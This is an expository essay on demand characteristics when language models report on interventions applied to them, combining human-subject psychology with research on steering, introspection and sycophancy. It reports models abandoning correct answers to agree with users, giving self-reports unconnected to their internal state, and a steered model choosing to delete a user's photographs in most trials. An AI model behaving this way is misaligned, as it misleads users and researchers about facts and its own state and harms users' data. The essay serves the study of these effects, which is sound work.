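# Demand characteristics when language models report on interventions applied to them

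## What a model's report that an intervention worked could mean

Demand characteristics are cues in an experiment from which a subject can infer the hypothesis or the result the experimenter hopes for. Psychologists first studied them in people, but they also matter in experiments with language models. Suppose a researcher tells a model that a procedure will make it calmer, carries out the procedure, and then asks the model how it feels. If the model says it feels calmer, the procedure may have worked, but the model could also have given that answer just because the researcher had told it what to expect.

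In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire for people, scored from 20 to 80. GPT-4 averaged 30.8. When the researchers put an account of a traumatic experience before each question, the average rose to 67.8. When they added a mindfulness exercise after the trauma text, it fell to 44.4. The most effective of their five exercises, with an average of 35.6, was one that GPT itself had written to suit chatbots. Whether the exercises calmed the model depends on how it arrives at its answers.

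### How a model answers, and how researchers intervene

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context consists of the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the output of any software it has used, and its own earlier replies. The model uses the context to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It turns the scores into probabilities, selects a token, adds it to the context and repeats the process. It produces a report such as "Yes, I feel calmer" in the same way as an answer about the capital of France.

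A language model computes its next-token scores, or logits, using its weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the model computes the activations afresh from each context. If a model has anything like a current state, the activations are the place to look for it. But the way a model generates text doesn't guarantee that its answer about that state depends on the activations it describes. Training data include demonstrations of introspection, as Lindsey points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), so a model can produce a plausible account of its inner workings that has no connection to them.

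An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's prompt, tools, activations or weights. Changing the prompt is cheapest: the mindfulness exercise only added words to GPT-4's context. A tool is a program the model can call, such as a calculator, and both its description and its output enter the context as text. Activation steering reaches inside the model. The researcher picks a layer and adds a vector to the activations there:

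h ← h + αv

Here h stands for the activations, v for a direction associated with some concept or trait, and α for the strength of the steering. To find v, researchers typically average the activations on texts that express the trait and subtract the average on texts that don't. Steering doesn't change the weights, and it can have unexpected effects. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites measurements in which one common type of steering vector pushed behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. So a model steered towards "calm" may be right when it denies feeling calmer.

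An intervention that works can change more than what a model says about itself. Fine-tuning, which is further training, changes the model's weights. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models that learned a belief about themselves while playing an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When the researchers removed that role, the models still chose the belief more often than chance. Their behaviour also changed. Models that had learned to think themselves worthless voiced their own needs less often than models that had learned the opposite, by 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points in four sets of models and by 6.9 points in Gemma-4-E4B.

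Prompts and tools affect a model through text, and so does any hint about their intended effect. Steering and fine-tuning add no text of their own, so a researcher can change the intervention without changing its description.

### Reports, cues and shams

A self-report is anything a model says or rates about its own state, accurate or not. The framing is the wording that describes the procedure to the model and indicates what result to expect. Framing makes up much, but not all, of the demand characteristics in these experiments. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, defined demand characteristics as the "totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject", and he counted the procedure itself among the cues. He observed that if an experimenter gives the same test twice with a treatment in between, even the dullest student knows that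 some change is expected. A model that fills in an anxiety questionnaire, reads a relaxation exercise and fills in the questionnaire again has much the same information in its context.

Cues may or may not change an answer, so Corneille and Lush (2022), in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, distinguish demand characteristics (the cues) from demand effects (the changes in outcome that the cues cause). For a model, a demand effect is how much the cues change its response when the intervention stays the same.

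A researcher can check for false positives with a sham intervention, a procedure that is described to the model as real but lacks the working part. If the model reports an effect in 15 of 100 sham runs, its false-positive rate is 15%. That rate applies only to the framing used in those runs, so a low rate under a neutral question does not show how often the model would say "yes" after a promise of relief.

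None of this depends on models having experiences. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor for questionnaire scores, and Lindsey sets aside the question of subjective experience. "Calmer" can mean a lower score and whatever differences in behaviour a researcher counts as calm.

### Four explanations of the same answer

The most straightforward reading is that the procedure changed the model and the model reported the change accurately. Lindsey also requires such a report to be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. A model that describes itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) is correct, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. Similarly, a procedure could calm a model that would have claimed to be calmer anyway.

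Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider experiments that contain only steered and unsteered trials. In these experiments, the model's state is unusual exactly when someone has altered its activations, so a correct "yes" could mean that the model noticed the alteration or only that it noticed something odd.

A model can also fail to report a real effect, so a "no" is weak evidence that nothing happened. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, steered several models along a direction that earlier researchers had derived from descriptions of pain. When asked what had changed, Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials. Yet a simple classifier separated pain from sadness in the models' activations with 98–100% accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B also had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs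 in 80–83% of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16–29% under sadness.

The intervention's description may itself have caused the reported change, as with a placebo. Benedetti (2025), in *The concept of placebo/nocebo response and effect*, distinguishes the placebo response from the placebo effect, which doctors often conflate. The response is all the improvement that follows a dummy treatment, including natural recovery and biased reporting. The effect is the part due to psychological factors such as expectation and learning, and isolating it requires an untreated comparison group. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave models a tool that brought relief only according to its description. He allows that the words could, like a placebo, shift a model's processing, and that the model could then report the shift faithfully. Corneille and Lush stress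 that demand characteristics can produce genuine experiences in people, so a report that follows the cues can still be true.

The comparison with medicine needs one adjustment, because every word in the context alters a model's activations, so any description causes some internal change. A placebo-like effect requires a change in something that calmness would influence other than the answer to "do you feel calmer?". If the description also made the model slower to abandon a failing task, that would be some evidence of such an effect.

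The description may also have changed the answer and nothing else that matters. The review *The Placebo Effect in Medicine and Clinical Practice* (2025) notes that patients sometimes report improvement to please their clinicians. Models show a related tendency, sycophancy, in which they agree with what a user believes or wants at the expense of accuracy. But a model can report calm without any wish to please, because a sentence reporting calm is a likely continuation of a passage that promises it.

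The remaining explanation is that the intervention distorts the answer directly. In Lindsey's example, someone stimulates a model to produce the word "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The model can give this answer without first detecting anything about its own state.

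One distortion of this kind is a yes-bias, a rise in affirmative answers that does not depend on whether "yes" is true. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found one in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. When they asked whether the model had detected an injected thought, the logit for "yes" before steering was 3.96 below the logit for "no", which is odds of roughly 1 to 52 against "yes". Strong steering at the first layer narrowed the gap by 3.19, which shortened the odds to about 1 to 2. But the same steering shifted the gap toward "yes" by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is plainly "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the first shift does not show that the model detected anything. Lindsey ran a similar check on the much larger Claude Opus 4.1 and found no rise in "yes" answers, so each model needs to be tested for the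 bias.

Experiments can distinguish between changing a model's state and only pushing its answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained models to track a position through a series of moves and write down each intermediate position. They then altered the internal value of one written position without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered position 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind, so later computation was using the new value.

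The researchers got different results with ordinary steering vectors, which they tested on word tasks such as translation. The vectors changed the answers, but only at 77 and 26 times the size of the natural change in the model's activations. When the researchers swapped the answer labels, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse. The tests cover a few selected tasks, but they show that a vector can make a model produce the desired word without putting the model into the state the word describes.

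### What each explanation predicts

Two changes to the experiment are relevant to all four explanations. The researcher can run a sham procedure, which removes the working part but keeps the words, or can leave the working part in place and reverse the words by telling the model that the procedure tends to cause agitation.

| Explanation of "I feel calmer" | Working part removed, same framing | Framing reversed, same working part |
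|---|---|---|
| Accurate report of a real effect | Reports of calm fall away | Reports of calm continue |
| Accurate report of a change caused by the description | Reports of calm continue, and so does the change in behaviour | Reports turn to agitation, and behaviour follows |
| Report shaped by the framing alone | Reports of calm continue, with no change in behaviour | Reports turn to agitation, with no change in behaviour |
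| Yes-bias from the intervention | "Yes" answers fall away | "Yes" answers continue, whatever the question |

In the reports, both changes separate the explanations into the same two pairs. Accurate reports of a real effect and yes-biased answers depend on the working part of the intervention, while placebo-like changes and answers shaped by the framing depend on the words. Running both tests makes this grouping more reliable, but the reports alone cannot distinguish the two explanations within either pair.

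To tell an accurate report from a yes-bias, the researcher needs to ask other questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses absurd ones, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and finds that in small models a general lean towards "yes" accounts for all of the apparent detection. The choice of question matters, because in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), steering barely raised "yes" answers to ordinary factual questions but raised them a good deal on questions that were closer to the one about injected thoughts and whose correct answer was no. The researcher can also ask both "do you feel calmer?" and "do you feel more agitated?", since a biased model will tend to agree to both. But if the researcher reverses the framing and rewrites the question to match, a biased model will tend to say "yes" to calm in one version and "yes" to agitation in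 the other, which looks like a demand effect.

Separating a placebo-like change from an answer shaped by the framing takes evidence from outside the report, either behaviour or measurements of the activations.

Removal also has to be complete. A steered model may write calm-sounding sentences that stay in the context after the steering stops, and the model can infer its state from them. Ferrara therefore asks for the report twice on the same altered transcript, once with the steering re-applied and once without it. Only the difference between the two answers can come from the internal state.

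The predictions for reversed framing assume that the model goes along with what it reads. Orne suspected that people who become fully aware of an experimenter's expectations may try so hard to be honest that they err in the opposite direction, and a model might also resist an obvious hint. Several explanations can also hold at once. For example, an intervention may have a real effect that the model exaggerates because it read a hopeful description. Factorial designs, which combine each framing with both the real and the sham procedure, let a researcher estimate how much the framing and the procedure each contribute.

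The mindfulness exercises are a harder case because they work through their wording, so removing an exercise also removes its suggestion of calm. Ben-Zion and colleagues also tried neutral texts, which lowered the scores less than any of the exercises, so extra text alone does not explain the drop. They varied the order of the answer options too, which makes a habit of picking by position an unlikely cause. But they measured the effect of the exercises only through the questionnaire, and one would expect a drop from 67.8 to 44.4 whether the model's wider behaviour had changed or it had merely read a soothing text before answering.

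## Experiments on how human subjects respond to the experimenter's hopes

Psychologists have long suspected that people tell experimenters what they want to hear. In 1908 A. H. Pierce complained of the typical subject's "cheerful willingness to assist the investigator". Half a century later Martin Orne, who studied hypnosis at Harvard Medical School, began to test how far that willingness goes.

### Pointless tasks and an invented symptom

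Orne wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an experimenter has over subjects who are awake. To test this, he needed a task that waking subjects would refuse or soon give up. In one attempt, he had them add neighbouring numbers on sheets of random digits. Each sheet took 224 additions and each subject got about 2,000 sheets, nearly 450,000 additions in all. The experimenter took away the subject's watch, promised to return eventually, and left. After five and a half hours the subject was still working, and the experimenter gave up waiting.

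Orne's team then made the job more frustrating. After each sheet, subjects had to pick up a card with further instructions, which were always to tear the finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. They still worked for several hours with little sign of hostility. When the researchers asked about the task afterwards, the subjects said they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar.

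Orne called this work "highly informal", with only three or four people in each group. It is also better evidence of obedience than of a wish to confirm a hypothesis, because Orne was hoping for a task that people would abandon. If his subjects were trying to help him, they had guessed wrong about what he wanted. A smaller demonstration suggests that the word "experiment" accounted for much of their compliance. When he asked acquaintances for a favour and then requested five push-ups, they typically asked "Why?", whereas similar people he asked to take part in a brief experiment responded to the same request with "Where?".

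A study of hypnosis gives better evidence that expectations shape results. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997) describe it in *The Person Behind the Look*, a chapter on the motives of research participants. Orne staged demonstrations of hypnosis for two sections of a psychology course. In one, the hypnotised volunteers developed a rigid dominant hand, and the class learned that this was a standard reaction to hypnosis. Orne had invented the symptom and suggested it to the volunteers. He then recruited nine students from each section and had them hypnotised by someone who did not know which demonstration they had seen. Five of the nine who had seen the invented symptom produced it, and none of the others did. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

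Three students in the comparison group went rigid in both hands, though nobody had told them to expect it. Orne attributed this to the tester, whose repeated checks for rigidity had unintentionally given them a cue.

Orne's explanation was that subjects have a stake in the experiment. Many hope to contribute to science, and they often ask at the end whether they have ruined the study. They treat the session as a problem to solve, working out the experimenter's hypothesis and responding in a way that supports it. He did not think this was usually deliberate. In one of his hypnosis experiments, the predicted effect appeared only in subjects who could state the hypothesis, and whether a subject had grasped it predicted performance better than the subject's own account of what he had done. But Orne also raised an objection to this kind of evidence. Subjects may infer the hypothesis from their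 own behaviour, in which case the behaviour explains their awareness of the hypothesis.

### The panic button

Orne used sensory deprivation research to separate the effects of cues from those of the treatment. In the 1950s, researchers began isolating volunteers from light, sound and touch, and reported hallucinations and other disturbances of perception. Orne (1969) pointed out in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* that the dramatic effects typically began about two-thirds of the way through a session, whether it lasted eight hours or three weeks, which lack of stimulation can't easily explain. Orne's group interviewed participants in such studies and found that they had known what behaviour to expect. The group also described the procedure to people who never underwent it (a quasi-control) and asked how they would react. Their guesses closely resembled the real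 results.

Orne and Karl Scheibe then designed an experiment, published in 1964, that was presented as a deprivation study but involved no actual deprivation. They told ten subjects they were in a study of "meaning deprivation", gave them a physical examination, took their medical histories and had them sign a form releasing the experimenters from legal liability. The experimenters assured them that the procedure was safe and pointed to an emergency tray of syringes and drugs as proof. Each subject then spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water, a sandwich and some optional arithmetic. The room had a microphone for reporting anything strange they saw, heard or smelled, and a red panic button for anyone who couldn't stand it any longer.

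Ten control subjects also spent four hours in the same conditions. They had no examination, release form or panic button, and the experimenters told them they were controls for a sensory deprivation study.

Both groups took a battery of tests from earlier deprivation research before and after the session. As Orne and Scheibe had predicted, the panic-button group showed more of the supposed effects of deprivation on 13 of the 14 measures that could be quantified. Six of the differences were significant at the 10% level, while one or two would be expected by chance. A combined test on all 14 measures gave a one-tailed probability of .001.

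In the terms used for language models, both groups received a sham intervention and only the framing differed, so the gap between them is a demand effect. Its size is harder to interpret, because telling people that they are controls is also a cue that little should happen to them. The panic button may have produced symptoms, the word "control" may have suppressed them, or both, and the study had no neutral group to distinguish these possibilities. The result also does not show that real deprivation has no effects. Orne (1966), in *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate*, concluded only that the usual trappings could account for many of the reported effects.

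Cues can also determine whether an effective treatment appears to work. Clinicians had found the tranquilliser meprobamate effective, but in controlled trials it did no better than a placebo. Fisher and colleagues investigated this conflict in a double-blind trial published in 1964, which Orne describes. Some of the doctors took a sceptical attitude towards medication and others took an enthusiastic one. Patients of the sceptical doctors did equally well on the drug and the placebo, while patients of the enthusiastic doctors did better on the drug. A researcher who subtracted the demand effect measured in the placebo group from the drug group's result would therefore get a different estimate of the drug's effect depending on which doctors had prescribed it.

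### Four roles a subject might take

Other psychologists accepted that subjects respond to cues but disagreed with Orne about why. In a 1972 review, Weber and Cook distinguished four roles that a subject might adopt. Each role implies different behavior once subjects have guessed the hypothesis. Suppose an experimenter hopes a relaxation exercise will make people calmer, the exercise does nothing, and the subjects have guessed this hope.

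| Role | What the subject is trying to do | Rating after the useless exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Help the experiment succeed | Calmer |
| Faithful | Follow the instructions and set suspicions aside | No change |
| Negativistic | Spoil the experiment | Less calm, or an arbitrary answer |
| Apprehensive | Make a good impression | Whatever seems healthiest or most competent |

The good role has some direct support. In *The Person Behind the Look*, Rosnow and Rosenthal report an experiment in which Irwin Silverman had students read a 250-word argument for televised lectures. The argument persuaded more of those who knew they were in an experiment. In *The good-subject effect*, Nichols and Maner (2008) had a confederate, someone secretly working with the researchers, tell 100 participants the supposed hypothesis beforehand. The participants tended to confirm it, but how much depended on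 their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter.

Silverman's study also fits the apprehensive role, because students who had to sign their opinions were easier to persuade than students who answered anonymously. Milton Rosenberg, who proposed this role, argued that subjects expect a psychologist to judge their mental health or ability and are anxious to do well. In most experiments, the same answer can both help the experimenter and make the subject look good. Sigall, Aronson and Van Hoose separated the two motives by suggesting that people who complied with the experimenter's wishes would be evaluated unfavourably, and found that subjects chose to look good. Adair and Schachter modified the experiment and found that subjects cooperated with the experimenter instead, but another team later found again that subjects preferred to look good.

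The anxiety that Rosenberg described has proved hard to find. Christensen (1982), in *Assessment of the Existence of the Anxiety Component in Evaluation Apprehension*, asked 250 students to rate how much they liked 15 photographed strangers, on a scale from −10 to +10. He told some of them that poor social perception was linked to mental illness and that mature people like strangers more. He told the others that they were a control group whose answers would be averaged. The hint raised the average total rating to 29.98, compared with 17.90 in the control group (roughly 2.0 and 1.2 per photograph). But the groups did not differ on a standard anxiety questionnaire, whether the students filled it in before reading the hint, straight afterwards or at the end. The students given the hint did rate the information sheet as more anxiety-provoking. They seem to have recognised that it could make people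 anxious without becoming anxious themselves.

The evidence for the faithful role is mostly null results. Fillenbaum deceived some participants in a 1966 learning experiment, found no significant difference between them and a control group, and concluded that subjects typically do not act on their suspicions. But the result would have been the same if the suspicions had been weak, or if participants had not known which way to adjust their answers.

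Some subjects may take the negativistic role. Corneille and Lush mention "survey trolls", who may inflate estimates of how many people believe in conspiracies. They also cite a study by Laney and colleagues in which the participants thought most likely to respond to demand characteristics showed the opposite effect. But a reversed effect can also come from subjects who want to help but have misread the hypothesis, or from the overcorrection that Orne suspected in subjects who see through an experiment.

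In *Positive Self-Presentation* (1981), Larry Christensen also reviewed the research on all four roles and found that none had conclusive support. He proposed instead that subjects have a single motive, to present themselves in the best light, and use whatever cues they find to do so. This explains a good deal, perhaps too much. Critics had already complained that Rosenberg's theory could explain opposite results, since changing one's mind can look like either weakness or flexibility. Christensen's theory has the same problem unless the researcher establishes beforehand which answer subjects consider flattering. The experiments provide much clearer evidence that cues change subjects' answers than of why they do.

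### How large demand effects are

The best summary of the size of these effects is *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, by Coles and colleagues, which combined 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers varied explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by g = 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). Here g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. If scores follow a normal distribution, a value of 0.21 means that the average person who received the cue scored higher than about 58% of those who did not.

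The average effect is small, but individual effects varied considerably, so cues could do almost nothing in some experiments and produce most of the result in others. The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average, not the range of effects a researcher should expect in a new experiment.

Demand effects may be relatively weak in surveys. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science designs with more than 12,000 participants in all, and argue that several features of online survey experiments make them robust to demand effects. This may fit Orne's view that subjects care more about the outcome of an experiment the more time, effort and discomfort they have put into it. He expected less involvement from a student filling in a questionnaire in class than from a volunteer who had travelled to a laboratory.

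The effect can also depend on whether a study measures stated intentions or behavior. Ji (2026), in *When Reported Intentions Don't Match Behavior*, showed 531 people messages about the risk of prediabetes. Ji told some participants the study's true purpose, which was to test persuasion, gave others a false purpose, and gave the rest none. Ji also varied whether a statement about persuasion appeared. Disclosing the true purpose increased people's stated intention to look for more information, but not how much they looked for.

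After the experiment, Ji asked participants how aware they had been of the hypothesis. This reported awareness statistically accounted for the whole increase in stated intentions, and intentions predicted decisions less well among participants who reported more awareness. Because the question came at the end, some participants may have worked out the hypothesis only then. But the contrast between intentions and behaviour doesn't depend on that question, and it is more relevant to studies of language models, which often rely on a questionnaire alone.

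An experimenter's expectations can also affect behaviour. Corneille and Lush describe a replication by Doyen and colleagues (2012) of a well-known experiment in which words associated with old age were supposed to make people walk more slowly. Participants walked slower or faster depending on which the experimenter expected. A change in behaviour is therefore stronger evidence than a change in self-report only if the people and procedures that measure it do not carry the same cues.

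### Saying what is expected and experiencing it

Evidence that cues changed a person's report does not show whether the person had the expected experience or only gave the expected answer. Corneille and Lush distinguish three ways a compliant subject can meet an experimenter's expectations. A subject who fakes gives the desired answer without having the experience. A subject who imagines produces the experience on purpose, much as a reader can be moved by a novel while knowing that the events are made up. In phenomenological control, a subject produces an experience to suit the situation without being aware of doing so, and the experience seems to happen by itself.

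Responses to hypnosis are the standard example of phenomenological control, but such control does not require a hypnotist. People differ in how readily they respond to suggestions, such as that a limb is paralysed, and these differences can remain stable for up to 25 years. Questionnaires that never mention hypnosis give similar results to hypnosis scales.

An ordinary suggestion can be enough to change what people report. Juhasz and Sarbin (1966) gave people distilled water and asked them to judge whether it contained salt. Some reported tasting it, and in later interviews about 30% of participants said they would testify to the taste at a murder trial. In other experiments, researchers told people what to expect, and people then reported psychedelic effects from placebos or pleasant tingling from recordings that lacked the features thought to cause it. Strong conviction makes outright faking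 less likely but does not rule it out, because people may defend an answer they have already committed to.

In the rubber hand illusion, a participant watches a brush stroke a rubber hand while another brush strokes their own hand, which is hidden from view. When the strokes coincide, many people report that the rubber hand feels like part of their body. The usual explanation is that the brain combines sight and touch and assigns the rubber hand to the body. Researchers commonly compare synchronous strokes with strokes that are out of time, which produce weaker reports.

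But a participant can probably guess what the brushing is meant to achieve. A faker would say that the rubber hand felt like their own when it hadn't, and an imaginer would deliberately picture it as their own. A participant exercising phenomenological control would really feel that the hand was theirs, with no sense of having produced the feeling. This last report would be true, but the experimenter would be wrong to attribute the experience to the matching of sight and touch. Lush and colleagues had earlier found that people who respond more readily to suggestion also tend to report a stronger illusion, as this account predicts.

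Out-of-time strokes control for expectations only if participants expect the same thing in both conditions. If they expect to feel something when the strokes match and nothing when they don't, their expectations change along with the stroking. Physiological measures can't always reveal faking, because participants can raise the electrical conductance of their skin by biting their tongue.

There are good reasons to doubt that expectations explain the whole illusion. Some people who have had strokes lose the sense that a limb is theirs, or feel that they have an extra one, and amputees can feel a missing limb. Patients often report these experiences spontaneously, outside any experiment that might have suggested them. The brain clearly has some mechanism for deciding what belongs to the body, and a rubber hand might engage it. The illusion's correlation with suggestibility could also have another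 explanation. Whatever makes someone responsive to suggestion might also make their sense of their own body easier to shift, which would produce the correlation even if expectations played no part in the illusion.

Even if participants could have guessed the expected result, their guess may not have produced it. Orne gives the example of a sleeping pill. If people who never take the pill hear it described and are asked to act as if they had taken it, they will do badly on a concentration test, just as people who took it would, yet the drug really does cause sleep. For the rubber hand illusion, the evidence supports expectation as a serious rival explanation but does not show that sight and touch contribute nothing.

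### Noticing the cue, wanting to act on it and being able to

Rosnow and several collaborators worked on a model of how cues bias results. As Rosnow and Rosenthal explain it, a cue biases the result only if the subject notices it, is motivated to act on it and is able to change the response accordingly.

Subjects who do not know they are in an experiment have no reason to look for cues. In a casino hotel with darkened windows, the psychologist Bruce Rind had a waiter tell guests about the weather. Guests tipped an average of 29% of the bill when told it was sunny and 19% when told it was raining. They were responding to what the waiter said about the weather and could hardly have been trying to confirm a hypothesis about tips.

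Even when people know they are in an experiment, it is hard to find out what they have noticed. Corneille and Lush trace a dispute about evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like a nonsense syllable such as "YOF" after seeing it paired with pleasant words. Insko and Oakes (1966) asked participants one question, whether they had felt they were supposed to rate the syllables in a particular way, and concluded that awareness of the hypothesis was not critical to the effect. Page (1969) asked 17 questions and found the effect only in participants who were aware of the hypothesis. Staats, one of the psychologists behind the original experiments, replied that by asking so many questions, Page had practically told participants to say they had worked out the hypothesis.

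Subjects may also conceal what they know. When Nichols and Maner interviewed their participants afterwards, none admitted having heard the hypothesis, although the confederate had told it to all of them. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance". A subject who knows too much may be disqualified, and the experimenter would then have to find a replacement, so neither is keen to look closely at what the subject knows.

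The motive condition explains why the same hint can affect people differently. A cooperative subject may follow it, a hostile one may defy it and an indifferent one may ignore it. This condition is the hardest to apply to language models, which can follow a cue without any wish to please. Even in people, a motivated response need not be a conscious decision. Corneille and Lush describe phenomenological control as goal-directed even though the person experiences it as involuntary.

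Subjects lack the capability to comply when their responses cannot change in the predicted direction. Someone who already gives the most favourable possible rating before a persuasive message cannot raise it afterwards, however much they want to oblige. But rating scales usually leave plenty of room for change, and Rosnow and Rosenthal think that a lack of capability seldom protects an experiment, because few researchers would design a study in which subjects could not produce the predicted result.

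A lie-detection experiment that Gustafson and Orne published in 1965 suggests that bodily responses are not safe from demand characteristics either. The researchers told one group that lie detectors fail on psychopaths and habitual liars, which gave its members a reason to want to be caught. They told another group that only intelligent and emotionally stable people can beat the machine. Each subject then drew a numbered card and denied having each number in turn, while a polygraph recorded changes in the skin's electrical properties.

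On the first round the groups did not differ significantly. The experimenter then told a randomly chosen half of each group that the machine had detected them, and told the other half that it had not. On the next round, subjects who had been told the outcome they didn't want responded more strongly to their own number and became easier to detect, while those who had been told the outcome they wanted responded less. As a result, people who wanted to be detected, and believed they had been, became harder to detect. The instructions had changed a physiological response, but the change did not help the subjects give the experimenter what they thought he wanted.

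## What sycophancy studies show about models as experimental subjects

Most of the evidence on how language models respond to what people hope to hear comes from research on sycophancy. These studies seldom ask a model about itself, but they show how easily its answers change, and a few test why.

### How researchers measure sycophancy

Two procedures are common in sycophancy studies. In the first, the researcher asks a question with a known answer, then asks it again with an added sentence such as "I believe the answer is B", where B is wrong. In the second, the model answers and the user then objects, with or without an argument. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites tests by Laban and colleagues in which a bare "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks.

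*THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief, and compares the model's answers to each question with and without that belief. Agreement alone is not enough, since the user may be right. Testing for a demand effect requires the same comparison, in which only the cue varies. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) also lets models answer "uncertain", because a model can give up a correct answer without adopting the user's wrong one.

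Small changes in wording affect how much sycophancy a study finds. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments that found much more sycophancy after statements than after questions, and more still when the user spoke in the first person. It can also be hard to tell whether a model is following the user's wishes. *CheatBench* (2026) asks models how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years, then asks again after the user mentions a plan to invest in an AI company. Models might lower their estimates to please the investor, but in an earlier check, every model also lowered its estimate for a user who was betting on a fall and would have wanted a higher one, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to sycophancy.

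### What training rewards

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task, and linked it to preference training, in which people pick the better of two responses. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model until its responses score well. In their study, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one. Training on such choices rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

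Newer measurements suggest that this preference for agreeable responses is fairly weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded pairs of responses from three datasets of human choices. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and in all three datasets the two responses usually tied. The preference was often strongest where the user was right.

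However, the averages combine collections with very different results. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment, a collection from five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. On contested claims about the nature of AI, the category closest to self-reports, people favoured agreement by 11.1 and 12.1 points in two collections and disagreement by 3.2 points in the third. So whether preference data reward a model for confirming a user's view of its inner life depends on who rated the responses.

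Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the usual explanation more directly by examining three small open models at each stage of training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict ordinary text, instruction tuning then trains it on sample conversations, and preference training follows. The researchers measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer, sided with a user's opinion or protected a user's self-image. After instruction tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

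A model can lean towards the user's view before anyone has trained it to win approval. After pre-training but before instruction tuning, all three models sided with the user's opinion in 71–72% of the answers that took a clear side. There were only two options, so a model unaffected by the user's opinion would have agreed with it about half the time. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial ones may develop differently.

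### Agreement without an audience

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers mostly measure sycophancy without involving any person whose approval the model could win, although the word suggests a wish for approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether the audience matters. They gave two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) factual questions that the models could answer, and added a false claim from the user. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it.

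The false claim moved the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. The models used the information about the audience in a separate decision where it affected how many points they could earn, so they had not simply ignored it. This is good evidence that the models were not trying to please the user in that conversation. It does not rule out a habit that was once rewarded with approval and now operates regardless of who is watching.

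Shapira and colleagues argue that models treat the user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. In their experiments, the same false claim also swayed models when it came from other sources. It had more effect when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but an apparently credible source, such as an expert, had far more effect than the user. The claim was especially persuasive when presented as the result of a lookup tool. Models that resisted users also tended to resist better evidence. Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a trustworthy source, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5.

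On this account, a model that reads "this procedure relieves stress" may treat the sentence as information about itself. That would be a sensible way to answer a factual question, but in an experiment the researcher would get the description back and learn nothing about the procedure. But the evidence for this account comes from questions of fact. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same mechanism produces flattering feedback or excessive sympathy, so the account may not extend to reports about inner states.

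### How sycophancy differs from a demand effect

The two effects overlap, but typical studies of them differ in four ways.

| | Sycophancy test | Demand effect in a self-report experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whose wish the cue signals | A user's | An experimenter's |
| How the model learns of it | The user states a belief or objects | The model often has to infer it from the procedure and questions |
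| What the answer is about | Usually the world | The model |
| Whether an answer key exists | Usually | Rarely |

The first difference can disappear because the experimenter often writes the user's messages. The second is a matter of degree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile that matched the user raised agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The matching profile's effect ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

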